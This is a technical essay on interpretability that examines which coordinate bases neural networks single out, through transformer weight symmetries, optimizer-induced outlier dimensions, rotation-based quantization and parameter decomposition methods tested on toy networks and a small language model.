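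Lachapelle and colleagues compared additive decoders with unrestricted ones on images of two moving balls, using ten random starts per setting. The table shows how well the learned factors matched the true ones, as an average percentage score.

| Training images | Unrestricted decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement only | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Movement in both directions, independent positions | 53.9 | 92.2 |
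| Movement in both directions, dependent positions | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images accurately, so good reconstruction was not enough to separate the balls. In the vertical case, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could still generate such images, because it had learned to draw each ball separately.

Matthes and colleagues also used an additive decoder for two balls that could swap places and whose colours ranged from green to red. They trained it on 300,000 images without occlusion. Since the order of the balls was arbitrary, they matched the balls to the learned factors before scoring. The average identifiability score was 99.6 percent, with a reported spread of 0.05 over five random starts. This is strong evidence that additivity works when its assumptions hold, but the decoder was additive by construction,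 so the experiment barely tests whether the contrast can find such a structure.

Computing the contrast for large images takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate the Jacobian. To reduce interactions, Brady and colleagues (2024) instead penalised a transformer decoder when a pixel drew on several factors through its attention weights. They added a second penalty on the amount of information in the learned inputs. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six objects, a score for the separation of factors in the Jacobian rose from 54.8 to 83.8 percent with both penalties. The information penalty alone gave 80.3 percent and the attention penalty alone gave 51.6, so most of the gain came from limiting information.

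### The outputs still need coordinates

These theorems allow curved changes of the inputs, but the Type D result still relies on fixed output coordinates, which are harder to justify in a hidden layer than in an image. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) relaxes other assumptions but keeps this one. It starts with a representation that is correct up to an unknown rotation of its inputs, then chooses the rotation that gives the Jacobian from inputs to observations the fewest nonzero entries. The supports of two inputs may overlap, and one may contain the other, as long as they are not identical. But an entry counts as nonzero if it is nonzero over any appreciable part of the data. Two balls that can each appear anywhere in an image both affect every pixel at some point, so their supports are identical and the condition fails.

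Zheng and colleagues also assume that the derivatives of an output with respect to the inputs it uses are linearly independent as functions. This excludes any linear map in which an output uses more than one input, because the derivatives are constants and any two constants are linearly dependent. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) likewise recovers the pattern of nonzero entries in the Jacobian, up to the order of its columns, but relies on sufficient nonlinearity and a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Rotating the observations would change the patterns that both methods use.

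Perpendicular columns do stay perpendicular after such a rotation. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses them to identify factors, first when the factors are statistically independent and then when they are dependent. For linear maps with perpendicular columns of equal length, statistical independence does not always single out one set of columns, because rotating independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged.

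Type Hₙ is even less sensitive to the output basis. If a mixed derivative is zero for every output, it is also zero for every linear combination of outputs, so any invertible linear change of the outputs preserves the criterion. The independence conditions on the derivatives also still hold after such a change. In principle, an analyst could therefore look for additive factors in a hidden layer without first choosing an output basis.

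The theorems for additive functions do not apply when a function has as many outputs as inputs and an invertible Jacobian. Its first derivatives then span the whole output space, so no nonzero second derivative can be independent of them. Type D independence is also trivial in this case, as it was for linear maps. Both approaches are informative mainly when a few factors produce many outputs, as in images. Many network layers have an output space no larger than their input space, and for these an analyst needs some other reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

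## Which coordinates does a neural network itself single out?

The output of a weight matrix feeds into another step of the network. If that step acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinates are part of the computation and an analyst cannot replace them. If the step allows a change of basis that later weights can undo, the analyst can choose the coordinates freely. A matrix's input and output can differ in this respect, so we need to examine each part of a network separately. The transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, has only a few kinds of part.

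### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream. An embedding matrix sets the vector's initial value. A series of blocks then read from the vector and add to it, and a normalisation step rescales it before each block reads it. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

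There are two kinds of block. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking language models, write both in the same form, as a linear map, a nonlinear operation and a second linear map. In an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), the matrix W_in maps the stream x to a layer of hidden units, a function σ acts on each unit separately, and W_out maps the results back to the stream. Leaving out constant offsets, the block adds

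W_out σ(W_in x).

The neurons are the hidden units after σ has acted.

An attention block moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four matrices. W_Q and W_K give every token a query and a key, and the inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how much weight the first token puts on the second. W_V gives every token a value. For each token, the head averages the values using these weights, and W_O writes the result to the stream.

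### What a nonlinearity lets through

To describe the hidden units of an MLP in other coordinates, we multiply W_in by an invertible matrix A. The nonlinearity then receives Az instead of z = W_in x. We try to compensate by replacing W_out with W_out B⁻¹ for some invertible B. The block now computes W_out B⁻¹σ(Az), which is the same as before for every z, whatever W_out is, exactly when

σ(Az) = Bσ(z).

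A change that passes this test is a function-preserving basis change. The matrices A that pass make up what *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the intertwiner group of σ. If σ does nothing, every invertible A passes with B = A. This freedom let a stack of linear layers split completely.

ReLU, the most common simple nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It blocks most changes of basis. Suppose A turns two hidden units z₁ and z₂ into z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The points (1, −1) and (1, −3) both become (1, 0) under ReLU. If we apply A first, they become (0, 2) and (−2, 4), and ReLU then gives (0, 2) and (0, 4). The matrix B would have to send (1, 0) to both of these points, so it doesn't exist.

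Godfrey and colleagues prove the general result by differentiating both sides. Write a_ij and b_ij for the entries of A and B, and σ′ for the slope of σ. Comparing how output i responds to z_j gives

σ′(a_i1 z₁ + a_i2 z₂ + …) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j).

Row i of A has at least one nonzero entry, a_ij, because A is invertible. If we hold z_j at a positive value, where the slope of ReLU is 1, the right-hand side is constant. If the row had a second nonzero entry, a_ik, we could vary z_k to make the sum inside the brackets take any value. The slope of ReLU would have to stay the same throughout, but it jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. So each row of A has exactly one nonzero entry, and these entries lie in different columns because A is invertible.

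The matrix A can therefore only reorder the units and multiply each by a number a. For ReLU, a must be positive. If a were negative, multiplying the input −1 by a before ReLU would give a positive number, while multiplying after ReLU would give zero. Any positive a works because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z).

The argument about rows requires only a slope that is not constant, so it applies to practically every nonlinearity that acts on one unit at a time. The allowed rescaling depends on the nonlinearity. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Scaling by λ before GELU can be replaced by scaling after it only if Φ(λx) is a fixed multiple of Φ(x) for all x, which holds only for λ = 1. GELU therefore allows only reordering. Rescaling fails gradually, because GELU and ReLU are nearly equal for large inputs. For standard normal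 inputs and large λ, Godfrey and colleagues estimate that scaling before GELU instead of after it changes the result by a root-mean-square average of about 0.127λ.

ReLU and GELU are equivalent here for finding mechanisms, because reordering or rescaling the rows of W_in doesn't change which entries are zero or the rank of a group of rows.

Many recent models use gated units instead. In the version called SwiGLU, two matrices read the stream, and the block computes

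W_out [Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. As Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, notes, the result is linear in W_up x when the gate stays the same. We can therefore multiply a row of W_up by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of W_out by it. The gate has no such freedom, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) gives the reason, which is that a factor cannot pass through Swish. Despite the linear path, we still cannot mix units. Each entry of W_up x meets its own gate value, and since the gates vary independently, no later matrix can undo a mixture of entries with different gates.

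Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU result on a five-layer image classifier with an accuracy of about 87 percent. At a chosen layer, they multiplied the weights before ReLU by either a random reordering and rescaling or a random rotation. They then froze everything up to that point and trained the later layers for 50 more passes through the data. The classifiers lost much less accuracy after reordering and rescaling than after rotation, as the theorem predicts.

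The theorem requires equality at every possible z. A particular network may allow other transformations, because z may not take every value in practice. For example, if two ReLU units are positive on every input, they behave as linear units and we can mix them. These extra transformations depend on the weights and the data, whereas the reorderings and rescalings are available in every ReLU network.

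### The residual stream

No function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream one by one. Apart from the normalisation, every part of the network reads the stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The first step allows any rotation Q, because a rotation does not alter length:

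RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x).

RMSNorm's learned scales depend on the coordinates, but they form a diagonal matrix that we can multiply into the next weight matrix in advance. Ashkboos and colleagues prove in *SliceGPT* that the transformer then computes the same function if we apply the orthogonal matrix Q to everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding, and undo it in everything that reads from the stream, including the unembedding. A general invertible matrix would not preserve the function, because it would lengthen some vectors more than others, and the division by length would then change what the blocks receive.

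The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, the vector whose entries are all equal. The subtraction is linear, though, so *SliceGPT* moves it into the matrices that write to the stream. The mean is then already zero, so LayerNorm acts as RMSNorm and the stream can again be rotated freely.

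An analyst should make the same adjustments before testing a weight matrix for splits. Multiplying in the scales changes no ranks if every scale is nonzero, but removing the mean can. Two rows of W_in that differ only along the removed direction look independent in the stored weights, even though they give the same output on every input.

The same rotation must apply to the whole residual stream, because each block adds its output to the sum of all earlier blocks' outputs. A rotation that makes one matrix block-diagonal may therefore hide the structure of the matrices in all the other layers.

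### Inside an attention head

An attention head uses queries and keys only through their inner products, which stay the same if we multiply the queries by an invertible matrix U and the keys by the inverse of its transpose. The head only takes a weighted average of the values before applying W_O, so we can also multiply W_V by an invertible matrix V and W_O by V⁻¹ without changing the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists both changes for every head. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that these changes and reordering the heads are the only changes of weights that preserve what an attention block computes. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same product W_QᵀW_K, which is true of almost all weights.

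Each head averages over the tokens with its own weights, so values from different heads cannot mix. This fixes the division into heads but not the coordinates within a head.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) removes most of the freedom to change the basis of queries and keys. It divides their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text, at a different speed for each pair. A query q and a key k then have the score qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. A change of basis leaves all scores unchanged only if it commutes with R for every distance. Because the speeds differ, such a change cannot mix pairs, just as different eigenvalues fix the eigenspaces of a map. Tran and colleagues show that we can only rotate and rescale within each pair. For a head with 128 query coordinates, this reduces the free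 entries of U from 16,384 to 128.

RoPE does not act on the values, so they are unaffected. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) makes this point about positional encodings in general. The older sinusoidal encoding does not restrict any part of the head, because it only adds a position vector to the input.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix, so *Dead-Direction Conditioners* allows one rotation per group instead of one per head.

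### Which sides are fixed

The table collects these results for RMSNorm, or for LayerNorm after the conversion in *SliceGPT*. "Free to rotate" means that one rotation applies to the whole stream.

| Matrix | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Fixed: one coordinate per token in the vocabulary | Free to rotate |
| W_Q and W_K, without RoPE | Free to rotate | Free within a head: any invertible change, compensated in the partner matrix |
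| W_Q and W_K, with RoPE | Free to rotate | Fixed pairs of coordinates, with rotation and rescaling inside each pair |
| W_V | Free to rotate | Free within a head: any invertible change |
| W_O | Free within a head: any invertible change | Free to rotate |
| W_in, or W_gate and W_up | Free to rotate | Fixed: one coordinate per neuron |
| W_out | Fixed: one coordinate per neuron | Free to rotate |
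| Unembedding | Free to rotate | Fixed: one score per token in the vocabulary |

The rank condition requires fixed coordinates on one side of the map and free coordinates on the other. For W_in, the output coordinates are fixed, so the condition applies to the rows, and the mechanisms are groups of neurons. For W_out, the input coordinates are fixed, so the condition applies to the columns. Groups of neurons are then separate when each group writes to a subspace of the stream that doesn't overlap with the span of the others. In a gated MLP, each neuron has one row in W_gate and another in W_up, and both belong in the same group.

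If the four outputs of the matrix M feed ReLU neurons, nothing later in the network can undo a rotation of two of those outputs. The rotated matrix would belong to a different network, so the fact that it does not split is not an objection to the split of M.

The condition is also informative here because an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates and 4,000 neurons, a random W_in does not split, but an organised one could have as many as 1,000 mechanisms, each with four neurons that read the same direction. W_out has the same proportions, with 4,000 columns of 1,000 entries each.

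The rank condition allows any invertible change of basis on the free side, but the stream allows only rotations, which reveal a split only if its groups read perpendicular directions. An analyst can use any basis for the stream to describe what a group of neurons responds to, but needs a rotation to rewrite the network itself so that the blocks are visible.

Apart from the division into heads, neither side of W_V or W_O has fixed coordinates, so each matrix splits completely whatever weights training produced. This holds even though the stream side allows only rotations. For W_V, we can choose value coordinates that make the rows perpendicular unit vectors, then rotate the stream until those rows lie along its axes. The product W_O W_V is a better object of study because the value coordinates cancel. Its input and output are both in the stream, so a rotation changes both sides together and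 leaves its eigenvalues and singular values unchanged.

### Rotated models in practice

Engineers rely on these freedoms to compress language models. Quantization stores each number in a few bits, usually as a multiple of a step size that many numbers share. A few large values force the step to be large, and the small values lose their detail. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by rotating the model first. It uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same absolute value, so a single large coordinate is spread evenly across all the coordinates. In the paper's plots of MLP inputs from a LLaMA-2 model, the outliers are gone after the rotation.

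The places where *QuaRot* needs extra computation match the table. Rotations of the stream, and those between W_V and W_O within a head, can be merged into the stored weights, so they add no computation when the model runs. A rotation of the neurons cannot be merged into W_gate and W_up, because the nonlinearity comes between those matrices and the rotation. The model must apply this rotation to every token after the nonlinearity, and only the inverse can be merged into W_out. Queries and keys also need a rotation at run time, after RoPE, as does any mixing of values between heads.

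The measurements combine the effects of rotation and rounding, so they give a limit on how much the rotation alone could have changed. Ashkboos and colleagues report perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. With all weights and activations at 8 bits, the rotated 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 5.50, against 5.47 for the original at 16 bits. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.33 and 3.32. At 4 bits, simple rounding of the rotated 7-billion model gave 8.37, while SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them, gave 83.12, although both start from the same function.

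*SliceGPT* uses the same freedom to shrink the model. It rotates the stream onto its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them, and deletes those with the least variation. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 while keeping 99 percent of its performance on standard tasks. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns which basis is best for quantization. In all these cases, the preferred basis comes from the data or the number format, since the network's function doesn't depend on the basis.

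### A basis that training favours

The outliers that *QuaRot* removes are puzzling because, if the function has no preferred basis for the stream, large values should not collect in particular coordinates. Tim Dettmers had drawn attention to these outliers in large transformers, where some coordinates held values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

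Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If a model stored its information along random directions, each direction would be spread over all the coordinates, and the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same activations at random.

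LayerNorm is unlikely to cause the outliers, because replacing it with a version that has no preferred basis did not remove them. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic are also an unlikely cause, because rotating a trained model changed its loss far less than retraining it from a different random start did.

The most informative test put fixed random rotations into the model before training. One version placed the same rotation between the stream and every block. The stream then had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers remained in the coordinates that the blocks used. Another version gave every read and every write its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished. The outliers thus depended on all the blocks sharing the coordinates in which their weights were stored. Both models learned as well as the original, so the model did not need the outliers.

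That suggested the cause was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the step too. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, it rescales the gradient (3, 1) to roughly (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient lies along one axis, Adam moves straight along that axis, so the direction of its step depends on the basis. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely cause but did not claim to have proved it.

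Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, later ran the missing comparison by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which explains why nobody repeats this on a large model. The result is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis in small transformers, but there may be additional causes in larger models.

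Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, finds that gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo treat rotated copies of a model alike, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the query and key coordinates in each head. When trained with Adam, the two models diverged at the first step. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 percent of their size, even though those products do not depend on the choice of query and key coordinates. The basis in which the weights are stored can therefore affect what a network learns, as well as how its weights look.

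In a simpler task, recovering a hidden matrix from too few measurements, Singh found that four optimizers unaffected by rotating the coordinates did better than five coordinate-dependent ones. However, one coordinate-dependent optimizer succeeded with a longer schedule, and Shampoo did worse than Adam at most of the matrix sizes tested.

Even gradient descent is sensitive to rescaling. Kim gives the example of a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is ab and whose loss is (ab)²/2. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent takes the first pair to (0.99, 0.99), with product 0.98, and the second to (9.999, 0), with product zero. The pairs change by different proportions because the larger weight has the smaller gradient. Kim also rescaled pairs of matrices partway through training a transformer with 124 million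 parameters. The loss barely changed immediately, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than without the edit. Restoring the balance between the matrices brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the unedited run's.

A direction may have a function in the network even if its alignment with an axis is a by-product of the optimizer used in training. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that outlier coordinates generally help the model predict common tokens. If we rotate the model, the direction of such a coordinate still helps predict those tokens, but it no longer coincides with a single coordinate.

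### Alignment with the activation function

Unlike stream coordinates, neurons have a basis that the function fixes. Activations need not line up with that basis, since a network could in principle spread every piece of information over many neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether the choice of nonlinearity causes them to align.

The method takes two directions that the nonlinearity makes special and rotates a third vector, the "spotlight", in the plane they span. At each angle, it measures the fraction of activation vectors that lie within a cone around the spotlight. In the main example, the cone extends about 26 degrees from the spotlight in every direction. If the activations cluster around the special directions, the fraction rises as the spotlight approaches each one and falls as it moves away.

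With an ordinary nonlinearity, the special directions are the neuron directions, so activations that align with one also align with the other. Bird separated the two by building activation functions that apply tanh, an S-shaped curve, along other directions. One network had 24 neurons and 48 special directions. The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and Bird examined the compressed layer. No nonlinearity came just before that layer, so the function's shape could not directly align the activations with the special directions. Bird trained the networks using gradient descent with momentum, which rules out the Adam optimizer as a cause of any alignment.

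After training, the activations clustered around the directions that the new activation functions singled out, or around their opposites, rather than around individual neurons. Untrained networks showed no such pattern. The clustering was uneven, with up to about 90 percent of the data in the spotlight in some planes and almost none in many others. The alignment followed the nonlinearity when Bird moved it, which is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes the alignment, but only in small image models with unusual activation functions.

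Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of ordinary ReLU image classifiers from different random starts and joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a linear connection. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. Low-rank connections did worse, although they had more adjustable parameters. With a connection that could mix neurons freely, the network lost almost no accuracy. The neurons of two such networks therefore correspond to a considerable extent, but some of what one network stores in a single neuron is spread over several in the other.

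## Do methods that decompose weights escape the choice of basis?

A rank-one component that reads the direction v and writes the direction u is the matrix uvᵀ. It takes the inner product of the input with v and multiplies u by the result. A change of basis gives u and v new coordinates, but the component stays the same object. This is true of each component when a weight matrix is written as a sum of them, but it does not show that the choice of components is independent of the basis.

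The difficulty is that any matrix of rank two or more is such a sum in endlessly many ways. If the write directions are the columns of U and the read directions are the columns of V, then W = UVᵀ. For any invertible matrix G,

UVᵀ = (UG)(G⁻¹Vᵀ),

so UG and G⁻¹Vᵀ give another set of components with the same sum. For example, if we start with the two mechanisms of M and let G have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the new components are those given by the columns of M′.

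Allowing more components than the rank adds freedom. For example, five unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, can each define a component that reads and writes along that vector. The sum of the five components, multiplied by two-fifths, is the identity map on the plane, which two components could also produce.

Every method therefore needs a criterion for choosing one sum, and that criterion can reintroduce a dependence on the basis. We can check for this by rewriting the network and its components in the same new coordinates and seeing whether the components' score changes.

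### Criteria from linear algebra

One such criterion is the singular value decomposition, which picks out the same components after a rotation of the basis but not after a shear. In 2022, Millidge and Black applied it to the MLP weights of the language model GPT-2 and to the product W_O W_V of its attention heads. They multiplied the singular vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each one promoted, and many of the lists had an obvious theme.

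The arbitrary choice of value coordinates cancels in W_O W_V. In an MLP, however, the neuron coordinates matter, and the method ignores them, since it finds the same read directions in W_in after the neurons are rotated. A list of related tokens also doesn't show that the network uses the component separately from the others. *Weights Read and Write Features* cites this work among early studies of singular vectors and describes the vectors' interpretability as limited.

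Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues used both the data and the next layer to choose their Local Interaction Basis (2024). They first drop directions in which a layer's activations barely vary and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then rotate to the singular directions of the Jacobian from that layer to the next, taken over the data, and drop directions that have little effect on the next layer.

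The chosen directions depend very little on the layer's stored coordinates. They are the eigenvectors of CH, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, H is the average of JᵀJ, and J is the Jacobian. A change of coordinates x′ = Px turns C into PCPᵀ and H into (P⁻¹)ᵀHP⁻¹, so CH becomes P(CH)P⁻¹. Its eigenvectors are the same directions in the new coordinates, even if P is a shear. The only remaining choice is how to measure length in the next layer. This basis gave sparser interactions than principal components in a network for modular addition and in an image classifier. It brought no substantial improvement in language models, so independence from the stored coordinates is not enough to find useful parts.

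Pearce and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead. Their bilinear layers multiply two linear functions of the input, Ax ⊙ Bx, and have no other nonlinearity. Any weighted sum of the outputs is then a quadratic function xᵀQx with a symmetric matrix Q, so it equals

λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …,

where the qₖ are perpendicular eigenvectors of Q and the λₖ are their eigenvalues. The neurons no longer appear in this formula. Pearce and colleagues found interpretable eigenvectors in image classifiers and small language models, often with only a few large eigenvalues.

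The eigenvectors still depend on how we measure lengths in the input space. For the product x₁x₂, they give ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If we halve the unit of x₂, so its values double, they give ⅛(x₁ + 2x₂)² − ⅛(x₁ − 2x₂)², which is the same function written with different directions. Neither version gives the simplest description, that the layer multiplies x₁ by x₂.

### Components that the network can do without

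Parameter decomposition chooses components by how a network uses its weights on different inputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of vectors called parameter components. They want the method to handle "basis-unaligned" mechanisms, which may be spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons, a single component could still contain all the weights involved. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

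Braun and colleagues require that the components add up to the original weights (faithfulness), that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and that each involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Their attribution-based method estimates a component's effect on the output from the gradient with respect to the weights. It then runs the network with only the k components that have the largest estimated effects, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The ideal simplicity penalty would be the total rank of the active components' matrices. Since rank takes only whole-number values, Braun and colleagues instead add up the singular values raised to a power below one.

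This method is expensive, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network. It is also sensitive to k, which researchers would not know in advance for a realistic model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore divide each matrix into rank-one subcomponents and find out which ones matter by ablation, meaning that they shrink or remove them. A small trained network assigns subcomponent c an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

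m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 protects the subcomponent completely, while an importance of 0 allows any amount of ablation. One loss penalises changes in the network's output, and another penalises high importance. Together they push g down wherever the network tolerates ablation.

The random combinations guard against a trivial solution that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe. One could create a separate component for every training example that produces the right output by itself and is important only on that example. These components would reproduce all the outputs but reveal nothing about the network. The scheme fails if the unimportant components can be present in any combination, because they then interfere with the output.

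Random masks seldom hit the worst combination, so the 2026 version of the method also searches for it, adjusting r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues add a remainder for each matrix, the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents, which this adversarial search can also remove. When a decomposition was trained without the search, the search could find masks that made the output worse than random.

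An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the idle circuits then each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. An adversary could make the remaining noise add up by removing only the idle circuits whose noise is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition with an adversary that must use the same r for a whole batch of inputs, so that it has to exploit systematic faults.

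A rank-one component isn't necessarily simple. If two unrelated circuits write the same direction u but read v₁ and v₂, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. In practice, some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on the sign of their input. The importance penalty can't separate these roles, since it is the same for one component needed on 500 tokens as for two needed on 250 each. A further penalty multiplies the number of tokens s on which a component matters by log₂(1 + s). This gives about 4,480 for the single component and 3,990 for the pair, so it favours the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form mainly by experiment and acknowledge that they have no principled general measure of simplicity.

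### Toy networks with known mechanisms

The basic test is a network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Few inputs are active at once, so the network can store all five as directions in a plane. Its first matrix has two rows and five columns, and the columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The five columns are the expected mechanisms, because the network uses each one only when its input is active.

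The rank condition would not find these five mechanisms. It gives two when the outputs are fixed, one per row, and only one when the inputs are fixed, because any three columns form a circuit. Parameter decomposition can find five because it takes into account which inputs occur together.

The stochastic method recovered the directions of the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000, both in this network and in one with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions. It recovered their lengths to within about 1 percent, whereas the attribution-based method shrank them by about 10 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) attribute the shrinkage to that method's penalty on singular values, which conflicts with the requirement that the components add up to the original weights. The stochastic method avoids this conflict because it penalises only importance.

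They then inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of the network. The stochastic method divided it into two subcomponents, even though five stored directions pass through it. Because the five directions form a pentagon, the five components that each read and write one direction add up to the identity only when multiplied by two-fifths. On an input along one direction, that direction's own component therefore produces just 40 percent of the required output, and the network would need the other components too. Two subcomponents can produce the full output with fewer components in use.

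A harder network has 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, and approximates xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input. The stochastic method divided W_in into 100 subcomponents, one per input. It divided W_out into 50 that were active together on every input, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single mechanism of rank 50. The earlier attribution-based method divided W_out into about 100 components, which they attribute to a bad choice of k. They did not know beforehand which answer for W_out was right, so the experiment is a clear test only for W_in.

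The penalty on importance also needs a suitable weight. When the weight was too low, many subcomponents of W_in responded to the same input. When it was too high, W_out split into roughly one subcomponent per input and the network's output became less accurate. In versions of this network with two or three MLP layers, the method found subcomponents in every layer for each input, though the results varied with the random start.

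A critic in the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argued that faithfulness, the requirement that the components add up to the weights, makes the method nearly useless. The critic reasoned that it can then only find an exact basis or return the whole linear map. A commenter, evidently one of the authors, replied that nonlinearities let the method separate parts of a matrix, because different parts become unnecessary when later neurons switch off on some inputs. The commenter added that if a network really applies the same linear map to everything, as W_out seems to do, the map should remain whole.

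They also disagreed about whether the method could find more subcomponents than a matrix's larger dimension. According to the reply, it can, although no toy model in the paper shows this directly. The pentagon example shows only that the number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied the adversarial method to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, allowing up to 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were in use by the end, and the model needed an average of 205 of these per token, about 2 percent.

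The decomposition reproduces the model only in part. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. With all subcomponents present and the remainders removed, the loss was 2.72, which the original model had reached after 82 percent of its training compute. With random ablation, the loss was 2.84, which the original had reached after 27 percent. With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance kept, it was 2.94, which the original had reached after 12 percent.

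Adversarial ablation did more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for 20 steps and 25 after 160. Ablating combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore still ruin the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition needs to withstand every possible combination.

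Only a small part of an attention matrix may be in use. In the second layer, W_Q is a 768 by 768 matrix, but only 15 of its subcomponents were in use, so their sum has rank at most 15. The rest of W_Q consists of the remainder and subcomponents that the model hardly ever needed on this data. W_K had 48 subcomponents in use, W_V had 226 and W_O had 97.

None of the subcomponents of W_Q and W_K was confined to one attention head. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the heads share computations, since a component that starts out spread over all the heads may stay that way. They therefore studied a pair of subcomponents, one in W_Q and one in W_K, that seemed to direct attention to recent tokens. Ablating the W_Q subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other W_Q subcomponents changed it very little. Removing the pair's contribution from the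 attention scores had a similar effect in every head that had attended to recent tokens.

This is compatible with the fixed division into heads, because several heads can read the same direction of the residual stream while each computes its own attention weights. The size of a subcomponent within a head is less meaningful, because we can double some query coordinates and halve the matching key coordinates without changing the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how strongly a query subcomponent interacts with a key subcomponent. This measure multiplies the two write directions, so the rescaling cancels.

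### Where coordinates come back in

"Basis-unaligned" is accurate in that the components may point in any direction, so the method does not assume that neurons or other coordinate axes are the right parts. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) go further and say that their method learns the basis for its interventions. But the result is independent of the stored coordinates only if the losses and the training are too.

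| Part of the method | What it depends on | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Output error after ablation | The network's final output | All function-preserving basis changes |
| Importance and frequency penalties | How often the network needs each component | All function-preserving basis changes |
| Rank-one constraint | The rank of each component | All invertible basis changes |
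| Singular-value penalty (attribution-based method only) | Lengths and angles | Rotations |
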